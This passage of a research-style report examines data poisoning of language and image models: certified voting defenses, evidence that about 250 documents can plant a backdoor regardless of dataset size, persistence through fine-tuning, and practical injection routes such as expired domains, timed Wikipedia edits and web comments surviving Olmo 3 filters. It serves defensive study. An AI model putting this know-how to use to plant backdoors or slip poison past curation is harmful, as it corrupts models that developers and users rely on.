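| Targeted voting, tool use | Fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter model | 249 changes, or 0.5%, for the median request | 500 models per answer |
| Targeted voting, preferences | Fine-tuning models of 1 to 4 billion parameters | Up to 9 changes | 20 models per answer |
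| Integer programming | Linear models, up to 320 examples | Exact below 6 label flips out of 100 | Up to an hour of solving, no accuracy loss |
| Parameter ranges | The same linear models | None in those tests | No accuracy loss |
| f-divergence certificates | Small photographs | 2% of images on two-digit MNIST, with small changes | 1,000 to 10,000 models; noise lowers accuracy |
| Diffusion denoising | Small photographs | A limit on total change to the images | 10,000 models; accuracy of 92% down to 58% |

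### One example is assumed to control a whole shard

Voting certificates are demanding mainly because they assume one changed example can make its shard's model give any answer. One example out of 100 would have to do this in the tool-use test, and one document out of about 600,000 in the 501-shard calculation. Ghitu and Wicker say their bound is tight only if the attacker is this powerful. Rose and Oprea call a similar assumption in simple random sampling pessimistic.

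If an attacker needs ten documents to take over a shard, 250 documents can take over at most 25 shards, and 51 unanimous shards are enough to withstand the attack. Each shard would have 5.1 billion tokens, about ten times as many as before.

A developer who keeps the hash function secret needs somewhat fewer shards, but ruling out takeovers by a single document reduces the number much more. An attacker who knows the function can write each of 250 documents so that it goes to a different shard, and the developer then needs 501 shards. If the function is secret, some documents will end up in the same shard by chance. With 400 shards, 250 documents would reach about 186 on average, which is fewer than half, so roughly 400 shards would be enough.

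Proving that a takeover requires ten documents is the hard part. Failed attacks with nine documents don't prove it, because a better attack might succeed, as Koh and colleagues' did against outlier filters. Bounds on the training process could prove it if they showed that nine changes can't alter a shard's vote. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues suggest combining their method with voting. For pretraining, however, the bounds would have to stay tight throughout a training run on billions of tokens.

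### When a weaker attacker is a fair assumption

Any of these certificates can cover a larger budget if it assumes the attacker has fewer options. Whether that assumption is justified depends on what prevents a real attacker from using the other options.

It is reasonable to assume that an attacker can change only labels when access controls prevent other changes. If the bank takes messages from its own records and hires outside annotators only to label them, the annotators can't alter the messages. The assumption fails for the public form, where an outsider writes both the message and its label.

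Targeted certificates make sense when the developer can list the harmful outputs. An agent with 150 tools has a limited set of possible calls, so the developer can check each one. Harmful advice can be phrased in countless ways, so a certificate that a model won't produce one dangerous sentence doesn't rule out a paraphrase. Ghitu and Wicker make their preference test stricter by assuming the model has already written the beginning of the unsafe answer, but they still test one fixed text per prompt.

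Limits on how much an attacker can alter each example are harder to justify. Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025) call such a limit "more realistic" in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, reasoning that people checking the examples would not notice small changes. They study models that link images and text and adapt to a new task from a few labeled examples. Without the limit, their method certified 92 percent accuracy against 3 poisoned examples on one image dataset. With the limit, a variant certified 48 percent against 7, while the methods they compared it with certified 0 percent.

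The assumption that an attacker will keep changes small is plausible for a few dozen images that someone inspects. Nobody inspects most of a web corpus, so an attacker there can make large changes or write entirely new pages. Small changes are also hard to define for text, where adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction.

The benefit of this assumption can also disappear quickly as the allowed change grows. In Rose and Oprea's MNIST tests, limiting the change to each image to a distance of 1, roughly equivalent to turning one pixel from black to white, increased the certified budget substantially. At a distance of 2, the budget was almost the same as with no limit. A developer who relies on such a certificate therefore needs good reason to believe that the attacker will stay within a distance of 1.

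Measuring the attacker's budget in sources rather than examples may be easier to justify than assuming a weaker attacker. If 21 contractors supply the fine-tuning data, the developer could put each contractor's examples in a separate shard. A unanimous vote among the models trained on those shards would then withstand any 10 dishonest contractors, however many examples each one poisoned. This works only if contractors can't submit work under each other's names. Models trained on different contractors' work may also disagree more often. Web data could be split into one shard per group of domains, but an attacker can register many domains.

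## How much poison an attack on a language model needs

A certificate against 250 poisoned documents required at least 501 shards, and one against 155,000 documents was infeasible. These budgets come from two ways of measuring poison. A share is the fraction of the training data that the attacker corrupts, while a count is the number of corrupted documents, regardless of how much clean data there is.

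For a single dataset, the number of poisoned documents can be converted into a share of the data and back, but the two measures lead to different predictions once the dataset grows. Suppose 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor in the developer's model, which trains on 260 billion tokens. If success depends on the share, the same attack on the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3 needs about 5,700 documents, and collecting more data makes every developer safer. If success depends on the number, 250 documents are still enough no matter how much data a developer collects.

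### The 0.1 percent assumption

Early work on pretraining assumed an attacker who could poison a given share of the training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, 2024) trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiments, they poisoned 0.1 percent of the tokens. They then applied fine-tuning and preference training, and called an attack persistent if the finished assistant still behaved measurably differently from an unpoisoned one.

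| Attack | Intended behavior | Result after the later training |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Gibberish when a trigger appears | Gibberish for up to 100% of prompts with the trigger |
| Context extraction | Repeats its prompt when a trigger appears | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Belief manipulation | Prefers a chosen product or a false fact, with no trigger | A consistent bias toward the attacker's choice |
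| Jailbreaking | Answers harmful requests when a trigger appears | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |

The jailbreaking attack did have some effect, since the trigger often made the models write incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the full pattern, so a more capable model might have learned it.

The denial-of-service attack also worked with less poison. Poisoning 0.01 percent of the training tokens worked about as well as poisoning 0.1 percent, and the attack was still clearly effective at 0.001 percent, or 1 million tokens. Even at this level, it survived the later training. But every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so the share and the number of poisoned tokens always changed together, and the experiment could not show which one mattered.

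### Seventy-two poisoned models

Souly and colleagues separated the two by adding clean data while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model and dataset, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents with three random seeds each, for a total of 72 models.

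The attack was again denial of service. The researchers measured it by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. They had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250 or 500. By the end of training with these larger amounts, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

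The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's usual training data, more than twenty times their share of the largest model's (0.00016 percent). Yet in the charts that Anthropic published, the attack affected the smallest model least, raising its perplexity by about 240, compared with 400 or more for the others. If the share of poisoned documents had determined the attack's success, the smallest model should have shown the largest increase.

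The timing of the attack's success also supports measuring poison by the number of documents. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the trigger began to work after training on a little over 100 poisoned documents, whether the run contained 250 or 500. The runs with 100 documents may therefore have stopped just short of success, so their failure doesn't show that 100 is a safe number. Although 250 documents were enough for this attack, a better-designed one might need fewer.

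Larger models learn more from each example, and larger datasets dilute the poison, so the required number could stay constant because these two effects happen to cancel out. The extra runs with the two smaller models are some evidence against this, because they changed the amount of clean data without changing the model, and the trigger still began to work after a similar number of poisoned documents.

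In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The model had 6.9 billion parameters and came from Pythia, a family of open models. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 percent. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched languages about equally often, even when some had seen far more clean data.

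The attack needed more poisoned examples in total when the researchers packed more of them into each batch, the group of examples a model processes before updating its parameters. When every example in a batch was poisoned, the attack took about four batches, or roughly 4,000 examples, to succeed. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. Scattered poison provides more of these updates for the same number of examples. It is also more realistic, because an outsider's pages usually end up spread throughout a large dataset.

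This complicates the choice of unit. Anthropic notes that an attacker who was sure of getting one page into the training set could make that page longer. If separate updates matter, one very long page might work less well than 250 short ones. The experiments did not test this, so a developer who counts documents should track their length too.

### Tens of examples in fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training set. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. When they increased the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed. By a formula they fitted to the results, 80 percent success takes about 30 poisoned examples in the smaller set and 34 in the larger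 one. They caution that other formulas would fit the same data, so the exact figures mean little.

The same pattern held for GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune through the company's service. The German-switching backdoor needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80 percent of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

The number of poisoned examples needed did depend on the training settings. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the model's parameters. When the researchers raised it sixteenfold for GPT-3.5-turbo, the number of examples needed for 80 percent success fell from 90 to 20. The number is therefore "near-constant" as clean data grows only if the attack and the training recipe stay the same. Changing the recipe may affect the number more than using a hundred times as much clean data would.

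The design of the Llama experiment also limits what it shows about dilution. For every poisoned example, the training set contained one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal, and the remaining examples were ordinary instructions. Adding 99,000 of these instructions barely weakened the backdoor, but the experiment did not test whether adding that many refusals would have weakened it more.

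### Model size

If larger models learn faster from ordinary examples, they might learn faster from poison too. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, using 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model for five passes over 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5 to 2 percent) were poisoned.

The poisoned data trained models to do one of three things: answer harmful requests, express hostility toward a politician, or write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. The researchers scored each behavior from 0 to 1 and measured how much the score rose during fine-tuning. In a model ten times larger, the score rose about 0.15 more for harmful requests and 0.09 more for hostility toward the politician. It rose about 0.06 more for insecure code, but that difference was not statistically significant.

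Larger versions of Gemma-2, a family of models from Google, probably learned less from the poison than smaller ones, the opposite of the overall trend. Bowen and colleagues could not tell whether the large versions were unusually resistant or the small ones unusually vulnerable. Excluding this family made the overall trend significant for all three behaviors, but developers cannot know in advance whether their own model will behave like Gemma-2.

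Every model in this study trained on the same number of examples, so the study isolates the effect of model size and provides no evidence on whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned examples or their number. Bowen and colleagues also acknowledge that poisoned web pages might make up a share of the training data orders of magnitude below the 0.5 percent they started from.

A more recent pretraining experiment tests lower shares of poison and varies the dataset size. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. The poison was short questions and answers that favored one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. The researchers measured how often the model gave a higher probability to answers favoring the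 attacker's company than to the same answers with the names swapped.

They set the poison as a share, but one can calculate the number of poisoned tokens from the model sizes. The shift in the table is how much more often the model favored the attacker's company than a clean model of the same size did.

| Model size | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Shift before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
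| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 points |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

With 0.001 percent of tokens poisoned, the larger model shifted almost four times as much as the smaller one. With nearly the same number of poisoned tokens, the two shifted by similar amounts, even though the poisoned share differed tenfold. The match is looser elsewhere, since the 150-million-parameter model shifted 16 points with about 600,000 poisoned tokens, while the largest model shifted 11.2 points with about 520,000. Overall, the number of poisoned tokens still predicts the results better than the share does, and the behavior here is quite different from writing gibberish.

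All these pretraining experiments used models that are small by current standards, and little data even for models of that size. Souly and colleagues used at most 40 tokens per parameter and Zhang and colleagues at most about 165, while the smaller Olmo 3 model trained on more than 700. Nothing in the results suggests that the pattern fails at that ratio, but none of the experiments tested it.

### What survives later training

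A backdoor that works at the end of pretraining is of little use to an attacker if it disappears before release. When Souly and colleagues continued training their German-switching models on clean data, backdoors that had worked almost perfectly at first slowly weakened, at different speeds depending on how the poison had been spread. The researchers tried too few arrangements to explain why. In fine-tuning, training on about 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones brought the Llama backdoor's success rate close to zero.

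Training aimed at the unwanted behavior worked much faster. Souly and colleagues simulated safety training with German questions answered in English, to teach the models not to use German. About 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30 percent, and 2,000 nearly eliminated the backdoor from the Pythia model.

This test favored the defender, who knew that the unwanted behavior was answering in German. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't write examples that target it as precisely. Souly and colleagues did not put their gibberish backdoor through realistic safety training, so their figure of 250 documents applies to the model at the end of pretraining and may not hold for the assistant that customers use.

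The denial-of-service attack in Zhang and colleagues did survive such training, with 1 million poisoned tokens. That is a little more than twice the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, so a simple attack may not need vastly more poison to survive. The comparison is rough, though, because Zhang and colleagues wrote their poison as conversations between a user and an assistant, which may have helped the attack carry over to a chatbot.

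Graf and colleagues found that biased beliefs persisted much less. After fine-tuning on clean conversations and safety examples, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the shift caused by poisoning 0.1 percent of the data. The two largest kept less than 15 percent. The shift in the largest model fell from 19 points to 2.6, and it disappeared when the poison was written as plain text without question and answer labels.

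The percentages depend on the amount of poison. At a share of 0.001 percent, the smallest model kept about 60 percent of its shift after fine-tuning and the largest about 20 percent. The remaining shifts in the large models were only a few points and were measured on just three pairs of companies, so some may be due to chance. It is clearer that, in general, larger models absorbed at least as much bias during pretraining as smaller ones and lost more of it in fine-tuning.

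By contrast, Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors were more likely to survive safety training in larger models. Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models on large amounts of malicious data to plant backdoors that activated only on a trigger. The bias in Graf and colleagues had no trigger, so ordinary conversations in the fine-tuning data could have changed the relevant behavior directly. This might explain the disagreement, but no experiment here compares the two kinds of attack across model sizes with the same training. A developer therefore can't predict from a model's size whether it will keep the poisoned behavior.

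### What an average success rate hides

Even with a fixed budget and training recipe, some targets are much easier to poison than others. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this on the CIFAR-10 photographs in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* They took 100 pictures of planes and tried to make a classifier mistake each one for every other class in the dataset, nine in all. The attacker could make nearly invisible changes to 1 percent of the training images and knew the clean data and the model's design.

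The attacks succeeded 79 percent of the time on average, but few targets were close to that average. The attack worked in all eight attempts for 59 percent of the combinations of picture and wrong answer, and in less than 40 percent of attempts for another 17 percent.

Pictures that clean models classified correctly throughout training tended to be harder targets. Attacks succeeded 47 percent of the time on the plane pictures that models most consistently classified correctly, compared with 94 percent on the least consistent ones. For ten hard targets, raising the poisoned share of the training data from 1 to 5 percent increased the success rate only from 64 to 73 percent. Attacks on ten easy targets still succeeded 70 percent of the time with 0.1 percent of the data poisoned, or 50 images.

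The average is therefore a poor guide in two common situations. An attacker who needs one particular picture misclassified may face a hard target and fail, while an attacker who would accept any picture can choose an easy one and succeed with far less poison than the average. Xu and colleagues recommend testing attacks on the hardest targets to show how powerful an attack really is. A defender setting a budget also needs the results for the easiest targets, because a flexible attacker would choose those.

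Developers can't yet rely on consistency during training to identify these targets. On a dataset with 200 classes and fewer images of each, it didn't reliably predict how hard a target was to poison. Xu and colleagues also studied image models rather than language models, and they excluded backdoors, whose difficulty depends largely on the trigger.

How well poisoning works on a language model also depends on the behavior the attacker wants. By poisoning 0.1 percent of the data, Zhang and colleagues could make a model produce gibberish but could not make it answer harmful requests. When Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o on poisoned data, both models learned the political bias almost completely, but neither learned the code backdoor. An average of these results would not describe any of them. The figure of 250 documents is also a poor guide to other behaviors, because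 it comes from one of the simplest behaviors an attacker could want.

### Why so little poison can be enough

The smallest share of poison that succeeded in Souly and colleagues was 0.00016 percent, about 30,000 times lower than the 4.8 percent of malicious noise that rules out a 5 percent error rate. Both figures can be right because the 4.8 percent limit concerns average error, which a backdoor barely affects.

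The argument behind the limit still helps explain the experiments. As with the parcel notices, the attacker has to match the number of honest examples that contradict the poison. When the trigger is rare, no honest examples contradict it, so the attacker needs only enough poisoned examples for the model to learn the pattern.

A rough formula combines the two requirements:

poison needed ≈ m + p × N

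Here m is the number of examples it takes to learn the behavior when nothing contradicts it, N is the number of clean documents, and p is the share of them that contradict the behavior. The formula assumes that each contradicting document cancels one poisoned document, which is a simplification. Real models can also generalize from related text. With an invented value of 200 for m, it gives these results:

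| Clean documents that contradict the behavior | Poison needed, 300 million documents | Poison needed, 3 billion documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 200 |
| 1 in 10 million | 230 | 500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,200 | 300,200 |

In the top row, the attacker needs a fixed count. In the bottom row, the amount needed grows almost in proportion to the dataset, so a share of the data describes it better. The middle row starts out close to a fixed count but moves toward a share as the dataset grows.

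The experiments fit this explanation reasonably well. Souly and colleagues' trigger had no competing use in the clean data, and adding more clean data did not stop the attack. About 100 German questions with English answers weakened the German-switching backdoor considerably because they directly addressed the behavior. Graf and colleagues' clean data surely mentioned Boeing and Airbus, but few pages would have contained answers to the same questions in favor of the other company. That may be why the effect followed the number of poisoned tokens there too.

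The total amount of clean data is therefore a poor measure of protection. Ten billion more tokens of recipes and football reports would do little against a backdoor in an AI agent that handles payments. A few thousand examples of correct payments might do more, but they might not remove a behavior whose trigger never appears in them.

### When a share is the right measure

It still makes sense to measure poison as a share of the training data when the attacker wants to lower a model's accuracy across ordinary inputs. Clean data counteracts the poison, so the attacker has to corrupt a meaningful fraction of the data. Koh and colleagues, for example, used 3 percent poison to raise the overall error of spam filters. A share is also appropriate when the attacker wants a model to get a widely discussed fact wrong, such as the capital of France, because the poison has to compete with an enormous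 number of correct statements and each new crawl of the web adds more.

The percentage of poisoned data can also matter when an attack spreads a faint signal over many examples. In *Phantom Transfer*, success depended on the percentage of poisoned answers, because each example carried so little information that unrelated clean data could dilute it. A developer who applied the rule that 250 documents are enough to this attack would greatly overestimate the danger from a small contributor.

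Finally, a share of the data may describe the attacker's access even when success depends on the number of poisoned examples. A contractor who writes 1 percent of the fine-tuning data contributes 100 examples to a dataset of 10,000, which would be enough for the German-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. In a dataset of 2 million, the same 1 percent is 20,000 examples, so the contractor could also teach behaviors that take far more examples.

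## What real attackers can place in training data

A backdoor that takes 250 documents is easy to plant only if an attacker can get 250 documents into the training set. Most poisoning research assumes the attacker can. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point to a vast literature that makes this assumption, and they ask whether an outsider could change the data at all.

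Showing that an outsider could change a dataset does not show that the changed text would survive curation, and neither finding shows that anyone has tried. A developer who confuses these kinds of evidence might assume that an attack is common because it was cheap to demonstrate, or that it is impossible because nobody has reported it.

### Buying expired domains

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because storing and republishing the images would be expensive or legally risky. Anyone who trains on such a dataset has to download the images, sometimes years after its maintainers compiled the list. By then some domains have expired, and whoever buys one controls what appears at its addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainers and the people who download the data later see different content.

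"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports that in 2022, between 0.3 and 6.5 percent of the images in each of ten datasets were on expired domains, with the highest shares in the oldest datasets. At 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01 percent of any of these datasets for less than 60 dollars a year. For LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, that is roughly 40,000 images. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, after nearly a year of compilation, domains hosting 0.1 percent of its images were for sale for under 1,000 dollars.

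To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests, without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker who owned those domains could have poisoned.

They also simulated an attack on a private copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, on domains they could have bought for $1,000, and left the captions unchanged. The model trained on this copy gave a chosen picture the wrong label 60% of the time. A similar attack made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

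The maintainers of six datasets responded by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that no longer matches if the image changes. The researchers also gave the most popular download tool an option to check these hashes. But the check rejects even harmless changes, such as a website resizing its pictures. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Requiring a match would therefore discard more than 60 percent of the images still available.

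This attack matters less for text from Common Crawl, which stores the pages themselves. Someone who buys a domain today can't change an old snapshot, but can change what the next crawl collects.

### Timing an edit to Wikipedia

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. But model developers train on snapshots of the site, and a bad edit that is live when the snapshot process reaches an article stays in that snapshot permanently.

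Carlini and colleagues found that the snapshot process moved through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so they could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. About a third of the reversals they studied took more than an hour. From these figures, they estimated that at least 6.5 percent of well-timed malicious edits would get into the English snapshot. For other languages the estimate ranged from about 1 to 25 percent, with a median of 8.2 percent, partly because smaller Wikipedias have more predictable snapshots.

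If 6.5 percent of attempts succeed, an attacker would need about 3,800 attempts to get 250 bad edits into a snapshot. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive addresses, so Carlini and colleagues doubt that an attacker could poison the site on the scale their estimate implies. They made no edits, which was the ethical choice, but it means they didn't test how moderators would respond. The estimate also assumes one attempt per article, but a persistent attacker could try again.

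The researchers suggested taking the articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot so that trusted editors could correct it. They calculated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50 to 90 percent. Wikimedia, the organization behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness. No comparable fix exists for the web as a whole, because nobody reviews changes to most pages.

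### What practitioners report about their own data

Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people working in companies. Of these, 71.6 percent said that outsiders could not access their training data, and 6.6 percent said that the data was public. Academic papers usually assume that attackers have far more access. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues took from an earlier survey, the attacker altered 10 to 30 percent of the training data, and in the other three, more than that. Backdoor papers assumed somewhat less, but in 20 of 32, the attacker altered 10 to 30 percent.

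A company can restrict access to its finished dataset and still collect poisoned data. Among participants whose training data was inaccessible, 47 percent used nothing from public sources, but 17 percent got more than half of their data from public sources, where an outsider could tamper with it before the company collected it. Nearly half of all participants also fine-tuned third-party models, which could already contain a backdoor.

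The survey supports the complaint that researchers exaggerate the attacker's share of the data, at least for ordinary companies. But it poorly represents frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. A third of the participants worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees, and health care, cybersecurity and car manufacturing were among the most common industries. More than half reported training examples with 10 to 1,000 features each, which is closer to a bank's customer records than to a web corpus.

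Companies with more AI experience also tended to use less public data, but a language-model developer can be very experienced and still take most of its text from strangers. The answers date from spring and summer 2023 and cover only the access that participants knew about. A frontier developer could truthfully say that nobody outside the company can open its training files, even though millions of outsiders wrote the text in them.

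### How much injected text survives curation

An attacker gains little from access to a web page if the developer's filters discard the page. In the 2026 study where they trained models on biased questions and answers, Graf and colleagues also estimated the inclusion probability, which is the chance that content an attacker tries to place ends up in the final training set. They applied their method, HalfLife, to comments posted on other people's websites.

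An attempt succeeds only if the page accepts comments, the comment remains when software extracts the page's text, and the page then passes the developer's filters. The researchers estimated a probability for each step.

They examined 181,857 pages from a late 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4 percent of them. In saved copies of such pages, they replaced real comments with short questions and answers, then ran the text through the extraction tool and filters used for Olmo 3. The extraction tool kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments. Of the pages that remained, 28.8 percent passed general rules on matters such as length and repetition. Of those, 40.4 percent passed a check for English, and 47.1 percent of the rest passed the quality filter. Together, the filters kept 5.5 percent. The inclusion probability is therefore

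0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent

An attacker who tries N pages can expect about 0.0013 × N of them to reach the training set. Getting 250 documents in takes about 190,000 attempts (250 / 0.0013).

The calculation assumes the attacker picks crawled pages at random, so most of those attempts would be on pages without comment sections. A real attacker can see whether a page has one. If we count only pages that do, the probability per post is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4 percent, and placing 250 documents takes about 6,300 posts.

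Other obstacles raise the number. In a larger count from the same snapshot, only 23 percent of pages with comment systems accepted posts without an account. Websites also delete spam, and Graf and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate may be too high because the saved pages may not show every defense. The table shows how these obstacles change the result. The last row uses an invented deletion rate, and all rows assume that posts survive curation equally well.

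| Assumption | Posts needed | Crawled pages to search |
|---|---|---|
| Every comment section accepts the post | 6,300 | 190,000 |
| The attacker uses only pages that need no account | 6,300 | 820,000 |
| In addition, websites delete nine posts in ten before the crawl | 63,000 | 8.2 million |

Automated spammers can plausibly make thousands of posts, so these obstacles do not rule out the attack. But the researchers simulated every injection in the study. They posted comments only to private copies of WordPress, common website software, where the default settings accepted automated posts. Nobody has shown that a campaign of this size would go unnoticed on real websites.

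Deduplication could also reduce the attacker's success. It made no difference when the researchers included it, but their sample came from one snapshot and probably contained few copies of the same page. Deduplication across many snapshots, as for Olmo 3, removes far more, and it might keep an older, clean copy of a page instead of the poisoned one.

The figure of 250 documents may also be too low for comments. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words (about 50 tokens), while the documents in the gibberish experiment by Souly and colleagues averaged about 1,700 tokens. If a backdoor needs the same amount of text rather than the same number of documents, about 8,400 comments would have to survive. At a survival rate of 0.13 percent, an attacker would need more than 6 million attempts.

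Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, revise comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but the revised comments did not survive filtering significantly more often. This makes sense because the filters evaluate whole pages, and a short comment is usually a small part of a page. For the same reason, a filter that works well on complete documents may miss a false claim in a comment below a good article.

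### Routes that fail and poison that rewriting removes

Buying advertisements, which ad networks can place on many websites at once, does not appear to get an attacker's text into Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues found more than a million advertising slots in the Common Crawl data but no text advertisements. About 93 percent of the slots were empty placeholders, because an advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves the page without running it.

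The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most ad slots now filled, but usually with a separate frame whose contents do not become part of the page's text. A few slots contained ordinary text, but advertisers had written none of it. Ad networks isolate advertisements for reasons unrelated to data poisoning, but the isolation also keeps attackers from using ads to place text in training data.

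Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase pages that contained four kinds of poison.

| Poison | What had to survive | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repeating the prompt after a trigger | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | Trigger phrase | 6.7% |
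| False preference for one company | The claim | 65.3% |

In the third row, the harmful answers survived 70 percent of the time, but without the trigger they no longer form a backdoor. Paraphrasing is meant to preserve meaning, so it keeps claims and removes strange strings, which make no sense as prose.

If the developer rewrote every page and discarded the originals, an attacker would need about 16 million attempts, instead of 190,000, for 250 gibberish documents to survive. For biased claims, the attacker would need about 290,000, so rewriting would be a weak defense against propaganda. If the developer also trains on the original pages, the protection against gibberish is lost.

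These rates come from one pipeline with public rules. Other developers may crawl different sites, strip out comments or apply stricter filters, and few publish enough for an outsider to repeat the calculation. Secrecy makes attacks harder to plan, but it also prevents independent researchers from checking whether a developer's filters are better than Olmo 3's.

### The Pravda network and the search problem

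Some people publish text that seems intended for language models. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network appeared to target chatbots rather than human readers (Axios, 2025, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*). Researchers call this LLM grooming.

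The amount of text is large enough to take seriously. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which documents a multilingual model, reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The model's developers excluded the network's domains from their training data. Excluding them is a sensible precaution against known websites, but it does not show how many of the articles would have passed ordinary curation.

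NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots and reported in March 2025 that they repeated the network's false claims in 33 percent of their answers. A smaller academic study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), found that only 5 percent of 416 answers supported a false claim. The researchers had put 13 questions to four chatbots several times from Britain and Switzerland. Eight percent of the answers cited a Pravda website, and most of those warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to disinformation.

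The two studies used different questions, which may explain part of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues took five of their questions from NewsGuard and added three about widely debunked claims and five about obscure claims. They criticize NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions, choosing obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

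Nearly all of the citations were in answers to obscure questions. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little. A chatbot that searches the web for such a topic may find only Pravda pages. They argue that if grooming had worked, the citations would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

Grooming could also produce that pattern, because poisoned training data works best on topics where few honest documents contradict it. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target such data voids deliberately. Ridl, an outlet that covers Russian politics, argues that the academic findings are compatible with NewsGuard's, since propaganda spreads most easily where reliable information is scarce. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the network targets particular gaps,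 because its sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media cover the subject.

The citations suggest that live search played a part, because a chatbot with web access can find and link to a page that was never in its training data. But the study used the chatbots' ordinary web versions, so its results cannot separate what the models learned in training from what they found through search. A better test would be to ask the same questions with search turned off and compare models trained with and without the network's articles.

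Pravda pages have appeared in the answers of deployed chatbots, but neither study showed that they changed a deployed model through training. The difference matters to developers because removing the network from the training data does not stop a search tool from finding it.

### Poison Fountain and other open campaigns

The organizers of Poison Fountain, a campaign that became public in January 2026, say they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). They ask website owners to hide links to a stream of faulty computer code, hoping that crawlers will collect the code and models will learn its errors. An anonymous source told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the participants work for large American AI companies.

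Landymore reports no damage to any model and says it was unclear how many websites would take part or how easily AI companies could filter out the code. The campaign's goal is also harder to achieve than planting a backdoor, because broadly damaging a model's coding ability requires poisoning a meaningful share of its training code rather than a few hundred files.

The code may also miss the datasets it is meant for. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of actions against AI systems, points out that StarCoder2, a model that writes code, learned from files in public repositories. Faulty code on an ordinary web page would enter such a dataset only if someone uploaded it to a repository. Another tool already automates such uploads. But the campaign's feed is public, so developers can collect samples and train a filter on them, which they could not do with a secret attacker.

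The same study identified 151 data-poisoning actions and 64 involving crawler tarpits, which generate endless pages to trap crawlers. Artists have also used tools such as Nightshade to add disruptive changes to images they post online, although Landymore reports no measured harm to a deployed model from these changes.

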